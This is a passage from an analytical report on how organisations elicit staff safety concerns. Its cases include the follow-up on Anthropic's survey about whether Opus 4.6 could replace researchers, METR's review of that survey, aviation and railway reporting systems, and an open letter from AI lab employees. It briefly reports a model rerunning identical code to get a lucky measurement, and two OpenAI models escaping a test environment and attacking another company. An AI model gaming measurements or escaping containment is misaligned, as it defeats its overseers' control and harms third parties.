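If an engineer writes in a survey that a test environment isn't properly sealed, her comment is of little use until somebody asks which environment she means. Other answers are ambiguous. If she writes that the environment is "fine for now", she may have checked it last week, or she may expect trouble after the next upgrade. She may also have misread the question. She might say no when asked whether she has a safety concern about any system, because she thinks of the test environment as infrastructure rather than a system.

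A second conversation can clear all this up, but it can also change a respondent's answer for bad reasons. She ticked a box on a survey, and now somebody has singled out her reply. If that person has a say in her career, she may take the question as a hint that she gave the wrong answer. She also has to explain a hunch that took her two seconds to write down, and she may drop it because she can't defend it, whether or not it was right. Or she may realise that she misunderstood the question. The notes will show only that she changed her answer, so readers can't tell whether she corrected a mistake or backed down.

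Careful wording helps follow-up questions get more detail without casting doubt on the concern. "Which environment did you mean?" does this, whereas "Are you sure it can reach the internet?" may lead the respondent to withdraw the concern. "How do you know?" works well during an interview but can sound like a challenge two days after a survey. "What did you see?" is safer and gets much the same information. But good wording can't make up for asking only some of the people, which is what happened at Anthropic in early 2026.

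### Five second conversations at Anthropic

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would require the company to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and explain how it had dealt with them. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out this level of ability, so it based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

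Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, but this time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. It asked whether Opus 4.6 had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks). Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

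Forecasting a model's abilities puts staff in a similar position to raising a safety concern. The five who didn't say "unlikely" had given the answer that would make more work for their employer and raise doubts about a product it was about to launch.

Anthropic contacted all five directly to clarify their views because, it explained, several had given other answers that seemed surprising. For example, they might think the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help, or report that it had made them only slightly more productive. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its headline result in the system card, the document it publishes about a model's testing, was that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become such a replacement. In a table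 entry in its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold", without mentioning the follow-up.

Anthropic had good reason to go back to the people who gave inconsistent answers, but it doesn't report looking for inconsistencies among the other eleven. At least one person in the survey estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 700%, and the card doesn't show how that person answered the question about replacing a researcher. If some of the five had too easy a threshold in mind, some of the eleven may have had one that was too hard.

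Following up only one side biases the count even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose a friendly, neutral conversation leads one person in five to switch sides, whichever answer they started with. Talking to all 16 would move about one of the five to "unlikely" and about two of the eleven the other way, so six would think the model could do the job. Talking only to the five would leave about four, and could never raise the total above five.

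Anthropic published the first answers in the system card, so outsiders could question the final ones. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a newsletter post about the card, thezvi quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who called the evidence flimsy. Ó hÉigeartaigh didn't expect the model to be dangerous, but he noted that only 11 of the 16 respondents had initially given the reassuring answer, and he saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure.

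Anthropic also acknowledged its uncertainty, calling the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", and decided to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. It hadn't set a pass mark for the survey in advance, but said it would expect a model over the threshold to get many yes answers from staff across most or all kinds of work. Five out of 16 might not have changed the decision, so the company had little to lose by putting both counts in the headline.

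### METR's review

In May 2026, METR published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which assessed the survey and the argument based on it. METR's evaluators read the survey questions and corresponded with Anthropic about the follow-up. They classed each problem they found as minor, significant or critical, and judged none critical.

They considered the selective follow-up a minor issue. They thought employees might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it had received only summaries of what the employees and the company had said. A summary would probably show an argument, but it might well not show that someone gave way because they wanted to get on with the person asking.

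A more serious problem emerged in the correspondence. One of the five had never directly answered that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic wrote that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but the company counted them among the participants who did not believe the model qualified. METR objected that this treated a missing response as a negative one. It suggested that a more accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer. METR prepared an updated review without this objection because it expected Anthropic to correct its report.

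The evaluators also criticised the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR classed this as a significant issue because Anthropic was using the survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. Asking the eleven for a number would have been more useful than asking the five to clarify.

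METR found smaller problems with the wording. Anthropic had called the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the level of safeguards at stake, and told staff at the top of the survey that it was a main input into whether the company could rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so an employee could easily guess which answer the company expected. Anthropic had also asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding but dropped the word from the Risk Report. This made the result sound a little stronger than it was, because someone who doubts that modest improvements would be enough may think that larger ones would be.

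Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if all of them had said "unlikely" at the first attempt, and Anthropic had picked them at random from a large staff, as many as one in six of their colleagues could have disagreed without the survey reaching any of them. METR, which has run randomised trials on developers' productivity, also doubted that people can judge how AI affects their own work. More interviews wouldn't solve that problem, since an interviewer can find out what someone meant but not whether they are right.

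METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied heavily on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original Risk Report.

METR and Anthropic were still working out how such reviews should run, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It did not veto or redact anything, but METR wants the company to have only the right to redact in future.

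### The survey of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a similar survey about its next major model, and this time it didn't change the answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of qualifying after three months of work on its scaffolding. Two weeks before, METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements about the earlier survey, though Anthropic doesn't say whether that affected how it handled this one.

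| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Thought it likely within three months (Opus 4.6), or gave it a 50% chance (Mythos Preview) | 3 | 4 |
| Everyone else | 11 | 13 |
| After follow-up | 15 "unlikely", 1 without a direct answer | No follow-up |

In their first answers, staff were about as likely to say that Opus 4.6 could do the job (five people, or 31%) as that Mythos Preview could (five people, or 28%), even though Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a striking leap over Opus 4.6. Anthropic's headline figure for Opus 4.6 is zero, so comparing that figure with the answers about Mythos Preview shows a jump from nobody to five people. The wording differed slightly between the surveys, as presumably did some of the people, and with numbers this small a real change could easily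 be hidden. The comparison of first answers is only possible because Anthropic published the raw answers from the first survey.

Anthropic wrote that it suspected the new numbers "would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had for the previous model, but that it hadn't held one. The earlier drop is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic had spoken only to people whose answers could bring the number down and so couldn't see whether talking to the others would raise it. Anthropic may be right, but a brief exchange with all 18 people would have tested its suspicion.

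The survey mattered less this time. Anthropic had changed the threshold in its policy from whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher to whether it could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic based its conclusion that Mythos Preview fell short mainly on its own daily use of the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made the judgement after talking to employees and watching how research was going.

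Anthropic described several of the model's failures to give readers something to check. In one, the model was trying to speed up some code and ran about 160 further experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. These examples are more informative than the survey in one way, because they show exactly what went wrong. But Anthropic chose them to illustrate the model's limitations, and a list of its best work might give a different impression.

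The card describes another case of selective follow-up. In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic investigated each claim and concluded that the contributions were real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. It acknowledged that focusing on positive claims introduced some selection bias. An employee who had overlooked the model's part in a discovery would have made no claim to investigate.

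### A fairer way to follow up

In a small survey, the simplest remedy is to follow up with everyone. Sixteen ten-minute conversations take less than three hours. In a larger survey, the organisation can follow up a random share of every kind of answer, including the reassuring ones, and should set the shares before it sees any results.

Suppose 200 people answer a survey, 30 report a safety concern and 170 don't. An interviewer talks to 15 of the 30 and 34 of the 170, picked at random. Of the 15, five turn out to have misread the question and have no concern. Of the 34, four turn out to have one after all, perhaps because they had assumed that only proven faults counted. Scaling up each group gives:

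30 × 10/15 = 20 people whose concern stands

170 × 4/34 = 20 people who have a concern but hadn't reported it

The corrected total is 40. Following up only the people who reported concerns would have given 20, and following up no one would have left the total at 30. The estimate of 40 is rough and could be off by about 17 in either direction by chance alone, mostly because 34 conversations represent 170 people. But unlike the 20, it is as likely to be too high as too low.

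The person who follows up should have no stake in the final count. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic doesn't say who contacted the five. The same message would feel quite different coming from the person who has to sign off the release than from a researcher in another department. Ideally, the interviewer doesn't know who gave which answer, so she can't steer people towards a particular one. She can explain the question again, let the person answer afresh, and only then compare the two answers and ask about any difference.

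The interviewer should keep the first answer in the file, in the person's own words, next to the revised answer and a short reason for the change. "I thought you meant with a person supervising it" means the person misunderstood the question. "I talked to Sam and he has seen it fail" is new information, and "I suppose I was being a bit dramatic" could be a real change of mind or someone backing down. If the interviewer still has to decide for herself whether an answer means yes or no, she should put it in a separate "unclear" category and quote it.

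Publishing both sets of answers takes only a sentence or two. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have written that five of 16 staff first thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, now or within three months, and that it contacted only those five, of whom four changed to "unlikely" and one gave no direct answer. Readers could then choose which count to use depending on whether they trusted the follow-up. METR recommended changes to the survey itself, such as neutral wording, more participants, a better description of their access to the model, and either an option for a chance below 1% or a box for any percentage. These changes would have left fewer answers to clarify.

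This procedure is meant for counting opinions and is poorly suited to urgent hazards. If the engineer reports an open route to the internet, the company should contact her that day, without waiting for the random draw. Selective follow-up is fine here because the aim is to find the route. Even if she now thinks she may have been mistaken, someone should still check the network, because that can settle whether the route exists. A forecast of what a model will be able to do in three months can't be checked so quickly, so it matters much more what led the forecaster to change her mind.

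### Asking again without exposing anyone

All of this is easy if the organisation knows who gave which answer. In an anonymous survey it doesn't, and contacting people would remove the anonymity that led some of them to answer honestly. One solution is to build the follow-up into the survey. After respondents submit their answers, the software can show a random fifth of them a clearer version of the question and ask them to answer again. They stay anonymous, and both answers go into the same file. But the follow-up questions have to be written in advance, so nobody can ask about the particular thing a respondent wrote.

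Following up an answer requires a way to reach the person who gave it. American aviation does this through an intermediary, NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can use the system to report hazards. The form has a strip for the reporter's name and telephone number. If the NASA analysts need to know more, they phone the reporter, which they call a callback. They then return the strip to the reporter and keep no copy. They leave identifying details out of the version that goes into the database.

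Callbacks work partly because NASA doesn't employ or license the pilots. An analyst who calls about a near miss wants a fuller account and has no reason to prefer that the pilot retract it. NASA also holds the pilot's name only briefly, which limits the time in which it could leak. Once the name is gone, however, nobody can ask the pilot further questions. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and pilots should know that before they take the call.

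An AI company could do something similar with a confidential survey. An outside firm would keep respondents' contact details for two weeks, ask people to clarify any answers it couldn't understand, and then delete the contact details.

CIRAS, the confidential reporting service for British railways, stays in contact with the worker for longer. Its staff talk to the worker about the concern, write it up without identifying details, and send it to the company responsible. When the company replies, CIRAS passes the answer back to the worker, who can object if it doesn't address the concern she raised. This requires CIRAS to hold her name while the case is open, and she has to trust it throughout.

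Two-way anonymous reporting tools allow follow-up questions without an intermediary who knows the reporter's name. The reporter typically receives a case number and a password when she submits a concern. She can log in later to read and answer questions, while the people handling the case know her only by the number. Anthropic's policy on reporting noncompliance provides for a tool of this kind. It is a standing channel rather than a survey, and because it is for noncompliance, an engineer may not think to use it for a hazard that breaks no rule. But a company could attach the same sort of mailbox to an anonymous survey and then ask a respondent which of its nine environments she meant.

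But each reply makes her easier to identify. If eight people use the environment she names, the date she noticed the route might narrow the field to two, and a remark about the tool she was using might leave only her. Whoever writes the questions should ask for one thing at a time, and only for what a colleague would need to find the fault. The company also shouldn't check the access records to find out who logged in.

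The respondent may never log in again, because she has lost the password, has said all she wants to say, or didn't like the tone of the first question. The company would then have only one sentence about an unsealed test environment and nobody to ask, though it could still check all nine test environments.

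## Asking in open forums: meetings, written threads and open letters

If an engineer says in a team meeting that a test environment isn't properly sealed, her colleagues can ask which one she means, and one of them may know why it is open to the internet. Most organisations already ask for concerns in meetings, but they usually do it by saying "Any concerns?" at the end and waiting a few seconds, and silence after that question is poor evidence that nobody has any.

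### What colleagues add

One person's remark can remind another of something she would not have thought to mention. In *Cognitive Stimulation in Brainstorming* (Dugosh, Paulus and colleagues, 2000), participants trying to think of ideas came up with more when they heard recordings of other people's ideas, both while they listened and afterwards, though this depended on how closely they paid attention. An interviewer can't easily reproduce this effect, because repeating a colleague's remark might reveal who said it.

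Colleagues can also correct a mistake immediately. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), Moshman and Geil gave students a well-known logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of students working alone got it right, compared with 75% of the groups. The puzzle suits groups because someone who sees the answer can show the others why it is right. A concern about an open internet route is similar, since a colleague can open a laptop and try to connect. But no such test can settle a worry that the company puts deadlines ahead of safety, so the group may go along with whoever is most senior or most confident.

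Finally, everyone in a forum learns who else is worried. When twelve people tell an interviewer about the same concern, only the interviewer learns that it is widespread. Most of the people in Milliken and colleagues' study who had kept quiet about a problem indicated that their coworkers knew about it too. Once a few people raise a problem in front of each other, it becomes common knowledge, meaning everyone knows about it and knows that the others know. It is then much less risky to raise again. Publishing survey results has some of this effect, but it doesn't tell an engineer which of her colleagues would back her up.

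### What a meeting leaves out

People in a meeting have to take turns, and this alone can reduce the number of ideas they produce. Researchers had known for decades that a group brainstorming together produces fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) investigated why. In one experiment, the members of four-person groups sat in separate rooms, with lights that showed when somebody else was talking and they had to wait. Even when they couldn't hear one another, the people who had to wait produced about half as many ideas as people who could speak whenever they liked. While they waited, they may have forgotten ideas or decided that they weren't worth mentioning.

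A 45-minute meeting of nine people allows five minutes each if everyone gets equal time. While two colleagues discuss the release date, an engineer with a vague doubt about the network may easily decide that the doubt can wait until next week.

Evaluation apprehension had a less clear effect. In another of Diehl and Stroebe's experiments, people working alone produced fewer ideas when they expected others to judge them. A further experiment, though, found no sign that this expectation reduced output more in groups than among individuals, and the researchers doubted that it explained much of the loss. But their participants risked little by making a bad suggestion. Someone who questions a colleague's test procedure in front of him risks more, so evaluation apprehension probably matters more for safety concerns than it did in the laboratory.

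People may also say things they don't believe to avoid disagreeing with the group. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Solomon Asch describes asking 123 male students to judge which of three lines matched another in length. Each student sat with a group of Asch's assistants, who on most trials all gave the same wrong answer aloud before his turn. The students went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, while people judging the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the students never went along with the group's wrong answers.

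If one assistant gave the right answer, the students made only about a quarter as many of these errors. Conformity also fell when a student could write his answer privately after hearing the others. Bond and Smith (1996) combined 133 studies of this kind from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, so the original figure may be too high for a team of engineers today. But Asch's students could see the right answer, whereas an engineer with a half-formed worry can't be nearly as sure that she is right, and calm colleagues may persuade her that she is wrong.

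A group can miss a hazard even if everyone is willing to talk. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose between three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, the researchers gave each member only some of that candidate's good points, so he looked worse to each of them than he was. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose him, even though their members had all the information between them.

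Part of the explanation is that a fact known to more people has more chances to come up. Suppose six people are at a meeting, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact that all six know has an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of being mentioned at least once, compared with 30% for a fact that only one person knows. The discussion will therefore be mostly about what everyone already knew, such as the tight deadline, and may never get to the open route that one engineer has seen.

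*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies, covering 3,189 groups, of how groups share information when making decisions. Groups mentioned far more of the information that everyone had than of the information only one member had. They were eight times less likely to find the best answer when the evidence was split among members than when everyone had all of it. Groups that mentioned a larger share of the information held by only one member made better decisions. Talking through a computer rather than face to face made no difference, so moving a meeting to a chat channel is unlikely to help much by itself.

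### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas entered the damaged wing and destroyed it, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had come off the tank on earlier flights, but nobody had seen such a large piece hit so late in the ascent, according to a NASA teaching case (2011).

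Engineers wanted pictures of Columbia's wing, and military equipment could have taken them. Spaceflight Now reports that engineers or managers asked for images three separate times, and that investigators counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. One came four days into the flight, when the engineer Rodney Rocha e-mailed to ask whether anyone had directed the crew to inspect the wing. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* reports that he got no answer.

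According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003), the chair of the mission management team, which was in charge of the flight, heard that somebody wanted images and asked around to find out who needed them. She did not ask the engineers who were studying the damage. Nobody she asked said they did, and NASA dropped the request. The engineers then had to prove that they needed the images, which was hard to do without seeing the wing.

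On 24 January a manager summarised the engineers' analysis for the mission management team. He told the team that the foam strike didn't threaten the crew's safety, but said little about how uncertain this was. When investigators later asked the engineers why they hadn't been more vocal, they said that their peers and managers might have ridiculed them for disagreeing. Rocha had written a strongly worded e-mail about the refusal to get images, but he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads, so he showed it to a colleague instead of sending it.

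Columbia had several of the problems seen in the experiments, and one that the experiments did not include. The chair did not ask most of the people with the strongest doubts. A better discussion in the management meeting would have made little difference unless somebody brought those doubts into the room, for example by asking each engineer for a written estimate of the danger and reading out every estimate.

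The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticized engineers as well as managers, calling the attitudes of both "clearly overconfident and often bureaucratic". The investigators knew how the flight had ended, and people who had private doubts before a disaster may remember them as stronger than they were. But the e-mails were written during the flight, so at least some of the doubts were real at the time.

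### Four pieces of paper

Seventeen years earlier, the physicist Richard Feynman had tried asking NASA staff to write their answers down. He was on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket and burned a hole in the fuel tank (Engineering & Science, 1987). Engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against the launch the night before. The company's head of engineering changed his recommendation after a senior manager told him during that discussion to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

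Feynman describes his experiment in *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988). At a meeting about the shuttle's main engines, he asked three engineers and their manager to each write down the probability that an engine failure would prevent a flight from being completed, before they discussed the risk. Two engineers gave answers that came to about 1 in 200, one as a joking percentage and the other as a careful statistical answer, and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it and listed what NASA based its judgement on. When Feynman pressed him, he said the engines were 100% reliable, then slightly less, and finally settled on a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

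The manager's figure was more than 300 times lower than any of the engineers'. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman reports a similar gap in estimates of the risk of losing the whole vehicle, which ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lowest from management. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimates.

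This was a demonstration with four people, so it can't show whether the engineers would have been less frank aloud. But writing the answers down kept anyone from adjusting his to match someone else's, and asking for numbers exposed a large disagreement that a phrase like "fairly safe" could have hidden. The method took a few minutes and almost no money. Feynman still had to talk to the engineers to learn why they expected failures.

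### Writing before talking

A team can run a meeting about safety concerns in much the same way:

1. The chair asks one question, such as "What, if anything, could go seriously wrong with the next release?" Everyone types an answer alone for ten minutes, and nobody speaks.
2. Somebody outside the team collects the answers and shows all of them on a screen in random order, without names.
3. The group goes through the list to make sure everyone understands each item. Anyone may explain an item, so the person who wrote it doesn't have to reveal herself.
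4. They discuss the items, starting with the most junior person. The chair speaks last.
5. Each person privately marks the items that worry her most. The chair then names someone to look into each item that the group can check, including those with only one mark.

This is close to the nominal group technique, which Delbecq and Van de Ven developed around 1970. In their version, people write silently, read out one idea each in turn until the lists are finished, discuss the ideas and then vote in private. In *The Effectiveness of Nominal, Delphi, and Interacting Group Decision Making Processes*, Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974) found that groups using the technique produced considerably more ideas than groups holding an ordinary discussion. However, the groups were working on a job description for student dormitory counsellors, which is a much safer subject than a colleague's mistakes.

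Voting works well for choosing a group's priority, but it is a dangerous way to decide which hazards are real. If only one engineer knows about an open network route, it may get one vote out of nine, but somebody should still check the network.

The evidence for letting juniors speak first is mostly indirect. Asch's students conformed after hearing other people's answers, and a manager's opinion probably has more influence than a stranger's. In *A Partial Test of Janis' Groupthink Model* (1985), Leana found that teams with directive leaders, who promoted their own solution, proposed and discussed fewer alternatives. Speaking first may be unpleasant for a new employee who doesn't know what her boss thinks, but it is easier if she is talking about a list already on the screen.

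The psychologist Gary Klein describes the premortem in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader asks the team to imagine that the project has failed badly, and everyone writes down reasons why. They then take turns reading out one reason each. Because the exercise calls for criticism, a person who finds a flaw is being helpful rather than disloyal. Klein has the project manager go first, contrary to the advice that juniors should speak first. That may be reasonable here because everyone has already written a list, and a manager who begins by admitting a mistake could make the others more candid.

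Klein claims that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. He cites *Back to the Future* (1989) by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which found that people gave more explanations for an outcome if they treated it as certain, but did not test whether the explanations were right. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem itself on people evaluating a university's plan for a flu epidemic. It lowered their confidence in the plan more than methods such as listing pros and cons did. Lowering confidence is useful if a team is overconfident, but the result doesn't show that a premortem finds more real hazards.

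### Question tools and written threads

In a large meeting, staff can type questions into a tool that displays them without names. Everyone can type at once, so nobody loses an idea while waiting to speak. In *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone* (1990), Connolly, Jessup and Valacich had groups exchange ideas by computer, either anonymously or under their names, with a planted member in each group who was either critical or supportive. The anonymous groups with a critic produced the most comments and original ideas. The named groups with a supporter produced the fewest of both but were the most satisfied. A company that judges its meetings by how pleasant people find them could easily choose a format that draws out fewer concerns.

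Most of these tools let staff vote for questions, and the chair answers the most popular ones. Facts known to only one person can again be missed, because colleagues tend to vote for what already concerns them. A question about bonuses may get 80 votes, while one about the network rules in a single test environment may get two. The chair should arrange for somebody to read all the questions, including those the meeting doesn't reach.

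Votes also influence later votes. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave some comments on a news-sharing site an extra positive vote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to vote for these comments, and their final ratings were 25% higher on average. A company can reduce this influence by hiding the totals until voting closes.

A discussion thread on a company chat system gives people time to think and check facts, and lets colleagues in other time zones contribute. But it usually shows names and keeps a permanent record that a manager or lawyer may read years later. Silence is also harder to interpret than in a meeting. If nobody replies to an engineer's message about the open route, her colleagues may think it unimportant, may each expect someone else to deal with it, or may not have seen it. Rocha could not have known which of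 these explained the silence after his first e-mail. Whoever starts such a thread should answer every concern, even if only to say who will look into it and by when.

### An open letter with a fixed text

In an open letter, a few people write the text first, and everyone else can only choose whether to sign. Signatories can see who else has signed, but they can't easily change the wording or ask what a sentence means.

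*Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of leading AI companies, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this development.

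The lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi admires the wording because people could sign it whether or not they thought a slowdown was already necessary. He describes the phrase about the need to "address emerging risks" as deliberately ambiguous. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the same phrase could mean today's security failures or human extinction. Both are probably right, because the vagueness brought in more signatures but made each one less informative.

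The ambiguity also made the statement easy to misreport. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Fortune that they didn't want a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accordingly described the statement as a request for tools to slow down if that ever became necessary.

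### What 1,134 signatures show

On the day of the launch, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted an unofficial copy of the list under the statement's own title, *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 70 public comments and 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 (24%) did not give a name. The copy looks reliable because its first twenty names match those on the official site, in the same order, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the same total for the launch. Soon afterwards the official site had 1,171 signatories and 76 comments, and by 9 September there were more than 1,300 signatories.

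The table adds up the launch-day entries for the four companies with the most signatories.

| Employer | Signatories | Without a name | Share without a name | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | Supported the statement |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | Supported its aim |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | Did not immediately reply to CNN |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | Declined to comment |

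The list shows that at least several hundred people at competing companies would publicly support this request. That is valuable in itself, because the signatories and their employers now know it. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed to create common knowledge. A Google engineer commented that people in China, the US and the various labs can coordinate once they see that the others also want to slow down.

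A count of signatures doesn't give the share of staff who agree. thezvi quotes estimates by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures on the first evening by each company's number of employees on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. Both the signatories and the employee counts include people in sales and recruitment as well as researchers. The Google figure is especially doubtful, since Trask's denominator seems to cover only DeepMind while some of the signatories work elsewhere in Google. The nine in ten Anthropic employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid, been on holiday or never seen the statement. Unlike a petition, a survey with a "no" option could begin to separate these groups.

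A signature also doesn't show how worried someone is. In the comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race", while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thought attempts to control the pace could do more harm than good. An OpenAI employee called his endorsement conflicted, and a Meta engineer wanted much more clarity about what pacing meant. thezvi concludes that many employees expect AI research to speed up soon and are terrified. Some of them clearly are, but we can't tell how many from the statement alone.

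The statement revealed very few specific hazards. Most commenters wrote about competition between companies and countries, and hardly any described a particular fault or decision at their own workplace. One Google employee was less cautious than most and said he worried that his company was contributing to the race. Publishing details of an insecure test environment would have been foolish, so a company can't treat an open letter as a substitute for asking its staff privately.

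Leaving out their names didn't make people more likely to comment, either. Only five of the 267 unnamed signatories left a comment (2%), compared with 65 of the 867 named ones (7%). Perhaps the unnamed signatories feared that their style or opinions would identify them, or cared less about the subject. They may also have been promised only confidentiality rather than anonymity. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that the signatories had passed an identity check, so the organisers may know who the unnamed ones are.

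### When the boss signs

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did several of the company's co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An engineer who agrees with her chief executive in public has little reason to fear retaliation and may even help her career, so her signature is weaker evidence of what she believes. A leader's signature might also put pressure on employees who disagree. This seems unlikely across a company where most people didn't sign, but a single missing name could be noticeable in a safety team of ten.

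An earlier letter, from 2024, had no such support and only 13 signatories, all current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising their concerns in public, and six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. They were criticising their own employers, whereas the signatories of 2026 were asking the government for help. This difference may explain the gap in numbers as well as the leaders' names do. Support from the top isn't always necessary for a long list, since more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter attacking their company's approach to AI (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*).

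Unnamed signatures made up 24% of the total at Anthropic and 18% at Meta. If support from leaders were the main thing that made people willing to give their names, unnamed signatures should have been rare at Anthropic and common at Meta. Staff at Meta had mixed signals from their leaders, since Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, published an argument against this kind of approach on the same day, according to Huxiu. Perhaps the most nervous people at Meta didn't sign at all, even without their names. In that case, each of Meta's 51 named signatures may be stronger evidence of the signatory's convictions than each of Anthropic's 405. But the Meta numbers are small, and the list doesn't show who signed before the leaders' names were public.

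The statement was also milder than what some signatories said later. In September one of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Two other signatories who still worked there, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then publicly confirmed some of what he had written. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Their views may have hardened over the summer, or they may already have held them in July but had no room to express them in the statement. A fixed text doesn't allow this kind of exchange, in which one person's post prompts others to speak.

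The organisers of a future letter could collect signatures from ordinary staff before telling anyone whether the leaders had signed, and then publish all the names together, so that a chief executive's signature has less influence on who signs. They could also ask each signatory one private question, such as how likely they think a serious accident is in the next two years, and publish only the spread of the answers. This would show readers whether the signatories meant roughly the same thing by the sentence they all agreed to.

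## Studies that used more than one method on the same question

If researchers find thirty safety concerns through interviews at one company and ten through a survey at another, the second company may simply be safer. To compare the methods, they have to put the same question to similar groups in different ways, preferably assigning people to methods at random. Nobody appears to have done this with engineers and the hazards they work on. The nearest controlled comparisons involve members of the public, hospital patients and people talking about their health. A few large technical workforces also answered questions from several investigators in turn, but not under controlled conditions.

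### Groups against private interviews

Kaplowitz (2000), in *Statistical analysis of sensitive topics in group and individual interviews*, compared 12 focus groups with 19 private interviews. The 97 participants lived year-round near the Chelem lagoon in Yucatán, Mexico. A professional moderator used the same guide to ask them all about the mangroves they shared. Socially sensitive topics were 18 times more likely to come up in an interview than in a focus group.

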